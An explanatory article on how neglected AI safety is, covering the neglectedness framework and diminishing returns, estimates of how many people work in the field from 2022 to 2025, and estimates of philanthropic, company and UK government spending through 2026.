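# How neglected is AI safety? Estimates of people and money, and the debate since 2022

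## What neglectedness means and what has to be decided before measuring it

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It includes technical research on making AI systems behave as intended and testing whether they do, as well as non-technical work on policy, governance, strategy and advocacy. Much of the field grew out of concern about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. One of the main arguments for joining or funding the field has been that very few people did either. This argument from neglectedness comes chiefly from effective altruism, a movement and research programme that uses evidence and reasoning to study how people can do the most good.

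In a 2022 introduction to the problem for 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, Benjamin Hilton estimated that about 300 people were working directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe and that spending in 2020 was around $50 million. He compared this with the billions spent on capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. How small these figures are, and whether their size is a reason to add more people and money, depends on some theory and on several decisions an estimator has to make before counting.

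### The framework

The theory began as a tool for choosing among American policy issues. In 2014 Holden Karnofsky, in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, listed three qualities that made a cause promising to a philanthropic funder: importance (how much humanitarian benefit a victory would bring), tractability (the prospects of winning one) and crowdedness (how much existing advocacy was already pushing for similar goals). Karnofsky thought that each quality could be judged only roughly, and that they overlapped, since gaps in the existing effort are a reason to hope that a newcomer will change something. Karnofsky's team later became Open Philanthropy and, in November 2025, Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety.

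A more exact version followed. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016) proposed it in a talk at Oxford, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turned it into a scoring system. Both start from the quantity a donor or job-seeker wants to know, the good that one more dollar or one more year of work would do, and split it into factors that multiply together:

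good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The three factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness. The intermediate units cancel, so the split adds no information, but people can estimate the parts more easily than the whole. Neglectedness is one divided by the total resources the problem already receives. An extra $100,000 is a 1% increase for a field that spends $10 million, and a 0.01% increase for one that spends $1 billion.

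Because funding differs so widely between problems, 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase in funding lowers the score by two points. A problem gets 12 points if it receives $100,000 a year or less, 8 points at $10 million and none at $100 billion. AI risk scores about 7 on Hilton's figures. Global health receives roughly $300 billion a year according to 80,000 Hours, which is more than the scale covers.

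A low total counts in favour of working on a problem only if other people are ignoring it for bad reasons. If they have looked and found nothing useful to do, more work may achieve little. The usual explanation for the neglect of AI risk is of the first kind. William MacAskill (2018), in *What are the most important moral problems of our time?*, put AI safety among the problems whose victims would mostly be people not yet born. These people can't buy things, vote or lobby today, so neither companies nor governments have much reason to spend on their behalf. This is a good explanation of why spending would be too low, but it doesn't show by how much, and it weakens to the extent that people alive now come to see the danger as their own.

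### Diminishing returns and the next dollar

Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first. Cotton-Barratt gave the example that the first book on superintelligence is a much bigger event than the 101st. In global health, expanding childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 money, according to 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*. Large funders then took up most of that work, and the cheapest programmes open to donors today cost about $3,000 per life saved.

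The usual assumption is that returns to spending are logarithmic. If a field already spends R each year, the total benefit is k × ln(R), where k is a constant that reflects the size and difficulty of the problem. The value of the next dollar is the slope of that curve, k/R, so if spending were ten times higher, the next dollar would be worth a tenth as much.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a field spends $10 million a year and that k is 100 units of benefit. Another $100,000 adds about 1 unit. If spending then rises twentyfold, to $200 million, the same $100,000 adds about 0.05 units. The growth still raises total benefit by 100 × ln(20), or about 300 units. The next donor should care about the marginal value of a dollar, which falls much further than the average value of the dollars added along the way. But this fall alone doesn't determine where the next donor should give. If the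 field's next dollar was once worth a hundred times as much as a rival cause's, and the rival hasn't changed, it is still worth five times as much.

In a series of essays for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research group at Oxford, Cotton-Barratt argued that returns are logarithmic because of how problems in a field tend to be distributed. If a field has twenty problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, twenty that cost $10 million and twenty that cost $100 million, solving the three groups costs $20 million, $200 million and $2 billion. As long as the harder problems don't tend to be more valuable, each group yields about the same benefit, so every tenfold increase in spending buys a similar amount of progress, which is what a logarithm describes. The result still holds when researchers don't fully know which problems are easy, though returns can then fall more slowly.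 In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulations, researchers worked simultaneously on 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. Doubling the resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal return by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 under the logarithmic rule.

That argument assumes many separate problems, none much larger than the others. If making advanced AI safe turns out to be closer to one large problem with one solution, a different derivation applies. For a single problem of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt divided by all the resources put in so far, whereas the formula above divides by this year's spending. The two totals move together when a field grows at a steady rate, so the choice between them matters mainly when funding jumps. A field that spent $10 million a year for ten years and then $200 million in the eleventh has raised its annual spending twentyfold but its cumulative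 total only threefold, from $100 million to $300 million. The right total depends on the kind of work. 80,000 Hours contrasts malaria nets, which wear out and need replacing, with research on a malaria vaccine, where everything learned since the beginning still counts. AI safety includes both kinds of work, since a research result lasts as long as it applies to current systems, but somebody has to test each new model afresh.

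The logarithmic rule is a default for fields one knows little about, and it should not be trusted in every case, most clearly when R is near zero. There k/R grows without limit, so the first dollar appears infinitely valuable. Real fields often need a minimum size to work. If a useful experiment takes $5 million of computing, the first $4 million buys nothing, and a lone researcher has nobody to check results or train as a successor. 80,000 Hours allows that returns may rise with size while fewer than about 100 people work on an issue, though it regards falling returns as the norm for broad areas.

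Early work can also make later work more productive by supplying methods, software and experienced supervisors. In that case k grows along with R, and the value of the next dollar falls more slowly than the formula implies, or even rises for a time. Cotton-Barratt's calculation also assumes that other funders do not react to a new contribution. But a grant may persuade them that the area is worthwhile, and if they give more as a result, each dollar of the grant is worth more than k/R. It may also lead them to withdraw because the best opportunities are already funded, in which case each dollar that replaces theirs is worth less to the problem.

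At the other extreme, returns may not diminish. In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) consider a problem in which each unit of work achieves as much as the last, so the number of people already working on it is no guide to whether another should join. They suggest estimating directly how much easier progress is now than it will be on average over the whole problem, which they call leverage. For AI safety, leverage would be more useful to know than a headcount, but it is harder to estimate because it depends on how much work the entire problem will take.

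### Unit, boundary and yardstick

Suppose the logarithmic rule holds well enough. An estimator still has to settle what R is, and three choices do most of the work.

One decision is which unit to use. Researchers count people, dollars, or either of them adjusted for quality. A headcount is easier to compile from staff pages and publications, but it counts a doctoral student who spends one day a week on the problem the same as a full-time research lead. Counting full-time equivalents (FTEs), so that two people working half-time make one, corrects for hours but not for differences in ability or judgement. Those differences may be larger: 80,000 Hours holds that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median one. Dollars cover computing and equipment as well as salaries, but they make a field look more crowded whenever its staff become more expensive. The 80,000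 Hours scale treats $1 million as equivalent to ten full-time staff, or $100,000 each. When the two measures disagree, 80,000 Hours uses the one that makes the problem look more crowded, reasoning that most of the resources will be there. A problem with 1,000 staff and $1 billion a year therefore scores 4, rather than the 6 it would score on staff alone.

People and money are also imperfect substitutes. Hilton named mentoring as a bottleneck, because a field that barely existed ten years earlier had very few senior people to bring others in. Such a field can have plenty of money but too few experienced supervisors, and a single figure for neglectedness doesn't show the difference.

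Estimates probably diverge most over which work to count. Hilton counted only direct work on existential safety, which left out broader work on AI ethics and safety, people still training for the field, and the hours spent writing the 80,000 Hours introduction itself. Someone who counts all research on making AI safe and fair will get a much larger number, and both counts can be correct. But the importance score and the resource count must cover the same problem. If the importance score reflects every harm that AI might do, the resources must include everything that people spend on addressing those harms. 80,000 Hours warns that anyone who wants to make a problem look more or less pressing can do so by redefining it, and that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones.

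It is harder to decide whether to count work that helps by accident. A company that trains a chatbot to follow instructions wants a better product, but may still learn something that reduces larger risks. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, where few institutes work on preventing the causes and most of the progress has probably come from general biomedical research. It recommends counting only direct effort and lowering the tractability score to compensate. Suppose a problem receives $100 million of direct spending and $900 million of equally useful indirect spending. Raising direct spending by 1% raises the effective total by only 0.1%, so it solves a tenth as much of the problem as it would if there were no indirect spending. If tractability is consistently lowered to reflect this, the result is the same as counting the full $1 billion. An analyst who counts only direct spending and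 forgets the correction overstates the value of the next dollar tenfold.

The last choice is what to compare spending with. Spending of $500 million a year is large compared with zero, ten times what another cause gets if that cause receives $50 million, and 1% of what is needed if solving the problem would take $50 billion a year. People have called fields neglected on the basis of each of these comparisons. Cotton-Barratt preferred the word "uncrowdedness" because some people use "neglected" to mean that few are working on a problem, and others use it to mean that the problem deserves more resources. A comparison with other causes suits an individual deciding where to go next, while a comparison with the amount needed suits a government or a whole society deciding how much to spend in total. A problem can be very neglected compared with what it needs but not compared with other causes.

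One comparison specific to AI safety is the ratio of safety spending to capabilities spending. The ratio vividly illustrates a society's priorities, but it does not appear in k/R. If companies double their spending on more powerful models while safety spending stays the same, the next safety dollar is worth the same as before, unless the extra capabilities bring the danger closer or make it harder to control, which they may well do. That effect belongs under the problem's importance or tractability, and its size has to be argued for separately because it cannot be read from the ratio alone.

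### Resources, attention and the chance of success

Neglectedness doesn't measure whether work will succeed. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the lack of people building perpetual motion machines is no reason to start building them. Neglectedness and the chance of success are easy to confuse because they can change the final answer by the same amount. In a worked example on nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt assumed spending of $5 billion a year, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion once the problem is solved, and a 50% chance of solving it by the time the world has put in 100 times the resources spent so far. Each further dollar then returns about $22. Either halving the chance of success or doubling the annual spending would reduce that to about $11. But evidence about one is not evidence about the other, since we learn about spending from budgets and about the chance of success from the state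 of the science.

Someone pessimistic about AI safety work can accept every estimate of how little the field receives and still decline to join it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* responds to this pessimism by appealing to factors other than neglectedness. It argues that several lines of research and policy look promising, and that with stakes this high, one would have to think the risk extremely hard to reduce before concluding that doing nothing was better. That is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks success is unlikely, but it has less force for someone who thinks most attempts do nothing or do harm, and who has other good uses for their time.

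Public attention is a separate measure, since a subject may get heavy newspaper coverage while only a few hundred people work on it. Karnofsky divided crowdedness into the attention an issue gets, the money interest groups put into it and the money philanthropists put into it. He noted that an issue can be crowded in one respect and empty in another, with a great deal of academic research, for instance, but little work by think tanks. Attention can still affect resources over the next few years, because concern among voters and executives can lead to larger budgets. 80,000 Hours advises considering future resources as well as current ones. This advice matters more to someone choosing a career that will last decades than to a donor whose grant will be spent by next summer.

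## Estimates of how many people work on AI safety

On 19 December 2022, 80,000 Hours raised Hilton's estimate from 300 people to 400. Hilton (2023) explained the new estimate in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* and gave it a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. About three-quarters of the 400 full-time equivalents were in technical research, and the rest were in strategy, governance and advocacy.

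### How Hilton reached 400

Hilton's estimate depended heavily on whom he left out. He included researchers, engineers and other staff who seemed to work directly on technical safety or governance. He excluded students, people working on AI ethics more broadly, and engineers whose systems might be useful to safety researchers but had some other main purpose. He also excluded people working on problems that could affect AI risk indirectly, such as conflict between great powers.

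Hilton then estimated the number who remained in three ways. The first began with AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field. He used the number of staff and researchers listed for each organisation to judge how many FTEs were working on existential risk. The result would be too low if AI Watch omitted organisations, and too high if it listed people twice or kept them after they had left.

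For another estimate, Hilton adapted a method by the researcher Gavin Leech, which adds a share of academic computer scientists to the staff of known organisations. Hilton adjusted the share to fit his narrower definition and made a similar allowance for academics in other subjects. He also used a list of organisations that Stephen McAleese had compiled in 2022, reclassifying a few to match the other two estimates.

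| Method | Technical FTEs, mean (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs, mean (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) |
| Leech's method | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) |
| McAleese's list | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) |

To combine them, Hilton took the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product:

technical: ∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312

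governance and strategy: ∛(151 × 100 × 81) ≈ 107

The sum is 419, or about 400 after rounding. An ordinary average would have given 458, because the 580 from Leech's method would have raised it. The geometric mean suits estimates that differ by multiples, as these do. Hilton combined the intervals by assuming that the uncertainty was roughly lognormal. This means the true figure is about as likely to be twice the estimate as half of it, so the final interval extends much further above 400 than below.

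The three methods are less independent than they look, because they all start from known organisations and would all miss a group that nobody had noticed. Only Leech's method includes a separate allowance for academia, and the upper bound of its interval for technical work is 1,848, more than three times as high as the others. University researchers were probably the largest unknown in these estimates.

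Hilton described the change from 300 to 400 as an improved estimate. He had spent three or four hours on the earlier figure and about two days on the later one. Plotting the figures as consecutive years would wrongly show the field growing by a third, which nobody had measured. Hilton stopped at two days because he doubted that more work would affect anyone's decisions. The field was very small on either figure, and the remaining uncertainty came mostly from poor data and judgements about what to include.

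Counting support staff could have tripled the estimate, to 1,200 people in January 2023. Hilton separately estimated that about 800 people worked in these complementary roles, by applying the ratio of all staff to researchers at organisations where AI Watch had enough data. The 90% interval ran from 2 to 2,357, so the 800 is hardly more than a guess.

### McAleese's count of organisations

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, September 2025) estimated that there were about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, compared with 300 and 100 in McAleese's 2022 count. The 2025 estimate used a longer list of organisations. An early version of the list included one organisation twice, and the corrected technical total is 604 FTEs across 67 active organisations.

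McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and then made what he called an intuitive guess. The largest technical entry is Britain's AI Security Institute, with 50 FTEs. Most entries are far smaller, often a professor's research group or a nonprofit with fewer than ten people.

He also fitted a curve to the technical total from 2010 to 2025 and found growth of 21% a year, with most of the increase coming after 2020. His older model had forecast 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below the new count. For non-technical work, he fitted a straight line and gave a growth rate of about 30% a year, which can only be an average because a straight line has no constant percentage rate.

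The 21% rate also needs caution, because McAleese had no yearly staff numbers and assumed that every organisation had always been the size it was in 2025. His data therefore list 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people were doing this kind of research then, whereas the model gave about 50. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. The fitted rate measures how quickly people founded organisations, weighted by their 2025 size. If an existing team grew from 10 people to 40, the curve would not show it.

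### How much of the increase is real

McAleese's tables can be used to roughly separate the field's growth from the effect of wider counting. On the technical list, organisations founded by the end of 2022 account for 386 FTEs, including 25 at three organisations that closed in 2024. Those founded since account for another 243. Using this list for both years and assuming, as McAleese does, that each organisation's size stayed constant, the technical field grew from 386 FTEs in 2022 to 604 in 2025, or about 16% a year. Comparing the 2022 estimate of 300 with 604 gives 26% a year. The 16% figure is probably too low because older organisations also hired during those years, and the 26% figure is probably too high because the 2022 list had gaps.

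More of the non-technical rise may come from wider counting. McAleese's table of these organisations lists 489 FTEs. About 195 of them are at bodies founded after 2022, including 50 at the European AI Office and 25 in governance work at the AI Security Institute. These are real additions to the field, even if some of the staff came from older groups. The other 294 are at organisations that existed in 2022, when McAleese estimated that only 100 people were doing this work. Some of those organisations must have expanded, but the list also includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which study the effects of AI on society much more broadly. Hilton's rules would have excluded much of their work.

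McAleese offered one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on the list. In 2022 he found 45 researchers on Google Scholar who gave AI governance as an interest, and by 2025 there were more than 300. Researchers choose these labels themselves, and this one became much more fashionable after ChatGPT, so the sevenfold rise is an upper bound on growth.

A commenter noticed that McAleese's revisions to past years always went up. In 2022 he estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but his newer data put the number above 100. The commenter suggested that McAleese may regularly discover people who have been in the field for years, in which case the present count would also be too low, by 50 to 100% if past revisions are a guide. McAleese explained that he had added organisations and dropped an earlier assumption that each one started with a single person and grew steadily.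 Dropping that assumption raises the old figures but gives no reason to raise the 2025 figure, so the commenter's correction is probably too large. The added organisations do suggest that a future list will include more people who are already working in the field today.

Another commenter thought that capabilities staff were growing by 30 to 40% a year, faster than safety staff. If so, safety researchers are becoming a smaller share of the AI workforce even as their number rises. But a growth rate based on founding dates isn't very comparable to one based on hiring. McAleese's numbers also look weakest for the largest AI companies, where much of the hiring happens.

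### From 1,100 to a few thousand

Others who know the field well believe it is larger. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* cites the total of 1,100 but suggests that the true number is "a few thousand", because, it says, the 2025 count covers only organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. This isn't quite accurate for the non-technical list, as the inclusion of the Ada Lovelace Institute shows, but it is a fair criticism of the technical one. A university researcher who studies how to make language models more reliable, but calls the subject machine learning, would probably not appear there.

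McAleese himself had suspected that academia was growing faster than the new nonprofits. In March 2024 a forum user, Vaipan, asked how the estimate of 400 had changed now that so many organisations had appeared. McAleese replied using his older model, which had the number of technical researchers growing by 28% a year. Applying that rate to all 400 people for a year and a half gives about 580. He added that the real number could be much higher because of academia.

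The later 80,000 Hours estimate also covers a wider subject. Hilton counted people working on existential risk from AI, mostly on the technical side. The later figure covers work on "the most important risks raised by AGI", where AGI means AI that can compete with people at nearly all mental work. 80,000 Hours includes among these risks small groups using AI to seize power, easier access to biological weapons, and the treatment of AI systems whose welfare might matter. A biosecurity specialist who now works mainly on AI could reasonably be counted in this total but not in Hilton's.

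Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave a similar figure for a narrower problem. He told a reader he was "pretty confident" that thousands rather than tens of thousands of people worked on misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend. He based this on knowing the organisations in the field. He said 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, but they were still unpublished.

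Neither of the higher figures comes with a list that others can check, so they are weaker evidence than McAleese's count for any particular number. They are more useful as evidence that his count is too low. The people it misses are mostly in universities and companies, and including them could plausibly double his total. Reaching 10,000 would require a much looser definition of safety work.

### Safety staff at the AI companies

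McAleese's technical list has 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Several readers thought these numbers too low, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese replied that he had worked from published research agendas and papers, and had included only teams working full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He accepted that he could be underestimating such fast-growing companies, and that many other employees might do some safety work, which would raise the true number of FTEs.

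Olson (2026) reached a much larger figure in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. She made what she called a rough estimate of how the companies divide their staff, and concluded that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary on a news digest site, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Mentat puts about 200 of them at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which would leave about 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

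This total is second-hand. Mentat notes that the counting method is undisclosed and that "safety" could cover several different jobs. A team that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice is doing safety work in one sense, but McAleese would not have counted it. Different definitions could explain much of the gap between the counts of 15 and 200 people at OpenAI. If all 373 people met McAleese's definition, replacing his three company entries with Olson's total would raise his technical count from 604 to about 890.

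The percentage of a company's staff who work on safety is harder to interpret than the number, because it falls when the company hires for other roles, such as sales. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a blog post written in response to Olson, put OpenAI's workforce at about 4,500 in March 2026, with plans for 8,000 by the end of the year. If OpenAI had 200 safety staff throughout, their share would fall from 4.4% to 2.5%.

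The companies could settle the question by publishing how many of their staff work on safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* recommends reporting how much AI research AI systems carry out themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate computing power, but it does not propose a count of safety staff. This makes some sense, because as AI systems take over more of the research, the number of people becomes a less reliable measure of how much work gets done, whether on safety or on capabilities.

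OpenAI's reorganisations show how hard it is to track these teams from outside. The company formed a Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and dissolved it in May 2024. Lazzaro (2024) suggested in Fortune that month that declining trust in OpenAI might be helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers. When a researcher moves between the two companies, both teams change size but the total number of people in the field stays the same.

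In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team after 16 months. Intelligibberish reported that the company moved the team's seven members to other work. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly the same month. In July OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left the company. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

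The most disputed case is the Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded it at the end of July. OpenAI denied this to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. The two accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams now hold these responsibilities, and nobody appears to have lost a job, so the change doesn't show that fewer people are doing the work. It may still matter for safety, because no single team now has an overall view of the risks. An estimator who counts only teams devoted full-time to safety, as McAleese did, could also end up excluding people who still do the same work.

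### People in training

The number of people trying to enter the field has grown quickly. Research training programmes expected about 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026, roughly twice McAleese's total for the whole field a year earlier. A few hundred more were likely to complete programmes in policy and governance. Many of the research programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

Most of these fellows should not be added to the headcount, because they are still learning and some attend more than one programme. MATS reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. Fellows across all programmes seem unlikely to match that rate in 2026. If 2,000 different people finished that year and 80% found such work, the field would gain 1,600 people, more than McAleese counted in total. MATS is also unusually prestigious, many other programmes are shorter or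 remote, and employers have too few senior researchers to supervise so many beginners. Fellows who do find jobs will be hard to count if they join a university department or a company's general research team, where McAleese's method would probably miss them.

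## Estimates of how much money goes to AI safety

Spending on AI safety has grown much faster than the number of people working on it. The earliest estimate, for 2014, was under $2 million, and funders' plans for 2026 come to well over $1 billion. Part of this rise comes from a change in how estimators count. The first estimators counted money when organisations spent it, while the most recent ones count a grant in the year a funder commits to it, even if it pays for three years of work.

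### Early figures

In 2014 two organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did almost all the work on existential risk from AI. Together they spent $1.75 million, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Spending roughly doubled to $3.3 million in 2015 and doubled again to $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some programme in the area. The $9 million often given for 2017 was a forecast made that February, which AI Impacts called a very loose guess. A chart in the same post gives $10.5 million, partly because it includes $1 million for a rationality training organisation.

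These totals probably overstate how much the work grew. Several researchers moved from nonprofits to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and AI Impacts assumed that each researcher there cost about $300,000 a year, including computing. A researcher on a small nonprofit budget could cost ten times as much after moving while doing much the same work.

80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) estimated that effective altruist donors gave $40 million to reduce risks from AI in 2019, about 10% of their giving to all causes. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, whose grants 80,000 Hours averaged over three years because they were large and irregular. The rest was a share of the $30 million a year that 80,000 Hours guessed other donors gave. The estimate excludes company spending, so it measures something different from the earlier $9 million figure, and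 the two can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that $10 million to $50 million went to AI safety in 2020. Hilton's estimate for that year, $50 million, is at the top of that range.

### McAleese's accounts for 2023

McAleese attempted a fuller estimate in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a 2023 forum post that he updated in January 2024. He counted only research on risks from advanced AI, such as existential risk, and left out work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation. He added up grants from the main funders' databases and made separate estimates for companies and universities.

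Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn, spent about $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, spent about $4.3 million. McAleese based the last figure on his estimate that two-thirds of the fund's $6.67 million in grants concerned AI. Open Philanthropy had given the fund $3.1 million that year, and he excluded such transfers from his chart to avoid counting them twice.

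Companies don't publish their safety budgets, so McAleese asked what their safety teams would cost if they were nonprofits:

company's contribution = safety staff × median salary × 2

The factor of two covers benefits, offices, computing and other expenses. He chose it after finding that total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, a technical nonprofit.

| Company | Safety staff | Cost per person | Contribution |
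|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5 to 20 | $400,000 | $1.6M to $15M |
| OpenAI | 5 to 20 | $600,000 | $2.9M to $20M |
| Anthropic | 10 to 40 | $600,000 | $6.2M to $32M |
| Conjecture | 5 to 15 | $300,000 | $1.2M to $5.5M |

Multiplying the middle of each staff range by the cost per person gives $5 million, $7.5 million, $15 million and $3 million, or $30.5 million in total. McAleese's simulation gave $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The simulation's range is narrower than the $12 million to $72 million obtained by adding the ends of the four ranges, because the estimates are unlikely to all be too low or all be too high. But they could share an error. If companies spend much more on computing than nonprofits do, as McAleese suspected, a factor of two is too low for all of them.

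His figure for universities is even less certain. His model gave estimates from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending mostly on whether related work on topics such as robustness counts. He settled on $1 million, which he called conservative, because he thought effective altruist funders already paid for most academic safety groups. A programme at America's National Science Foundation added $10 million in 2023, though Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of the programme's two-year budget.

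McAleese gave no total, but these items plus about $2 million from individual donors add up to roughly $125 million. When he updated the post again in January 2025, he added 2024 to the chart and left the 2023 sums unchanged.

### The higher figures for 2022

Other people had already given much larger estimates in a forum discussion that began when Rockwell (2023), in *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?*, asked for a standard by which to judge the field. Thomas Larsen estimated that Open Philanthropy had given $65 million in 2022, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX $100 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister funds $5 million, while company safety teams had cost $50 million. He put the total at $200 million or more; these figures add up to $220 million.

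Eli Rose, who worked on community-building at Open Philanthropy, thought the estimate of its contribution should be higher. Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants for AI safety and for building up the longtermist community came to about $155 million. Rose counted 75% of this, or about $115 million, as AI safety spending. Another commenter then suggested a total of around $300 million.

FTX grants and community-building account for most of the difference between Larsen's estimate and McAleese's. With Rose's correction, Larsen's components add up to $270 million. McAleese found only about $32 million of AI safety grants from FTX, and some of that money may never have reached recipients because FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Using his FTX figure lowers Larsen's total by $68 million, and leaving out community-building lowers it by another $50 million. The remaining $152 million isn't far from the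 $125 million for 2023. Larsen also expected spending to fall in 2023 because of FTX's bankruptcy.

The FTX disagreement is factual, and McAleese's figure is better supported because it comes from the fund's own list of grants. Whether to count community-building depends on how AI safety spending is defined. Programmes that persuade students to work on AI safety add to the field's resources, but the same grants often also paid for encouraging students to work on other problems, such as pandemics.

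### Philanthropy from 2024 to 2026

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since greatly increased its funding. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building the field. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion by the end of the year, having committed $352 million in August alone.

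These figures aren't comparable with McAleese's $46 million for 2023 because they cover more kinds of work and count commitments. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Coefficient Giving's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Grantees will spend well below $1 billion in 2026.

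The best source on other funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the funding platform Manifund updated on 1 November. It gives a 2025 total and an expected 2026 total for each funder, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Main weakness of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Includes multi-year commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | An estimate; grants unpublished |
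| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target from a page since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | An upper limit covering all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | A plan from a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Smaller rounds still to come |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Results unpublished |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
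| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | Mostly estimates |

Manifund doesn't add up the columns, which come to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving provides over half of the 2026 total. Some money appears twice, as when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants. Manifund thinks this overlap is too small to change the overall picture, and the guesses matter more. The 2026 total would still be almost $1.4 billion, more than twice the 2025 total, if the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing, Longview and Macroscopic only matched their 2025 giving, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund gave the $25 million that another Manifund database estimates.

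That database, Trace, had recorded $3.5 billion of AI safety funding across all years by November. Its totals are rough, because Manifund mostly uses AI to label grants by cause and makes guesses for funders that don't report. If the bulletin is right, annual giving will have risen by a factor of 3.3 in 2026. Cumulative giving will have risen by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1, depending on how much of the year's money Trace already includes. For research whose results last, the cumulative increase is the better guide to how far the value of the next dollar has fallen.

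Company spending has probably grown too. At McAleese's $600,000 per person, the 373 safety staff in Olson's 2026 estimate would cost about $224 million a year. This figure depends on her broad definition of safety and on the cost per person staying at its 2023 level.

### Government money

In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, the forerunner of its AI Security Institute. The country's science department, DSIT (2025), planned to give the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30 to maintain its current operations. That annual £60 million is about $80 million, less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. McAleese counted 75 people doing technical and governance work at the institute in 2025.

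In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This would raise the institute's annual budget by half if spread over four years, or triple that year's budget if spent in one.

The £120 million was part of a package of about £600 million, most of which falls outside AI safety as McAleese defined it. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reports that the largest part goes to biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens. These would help if someone used AI to make a dangerous virus, but also in a natural epidemic. Counting the whole package as AI safety would make Britain's funding for it look several times larger than it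 is.

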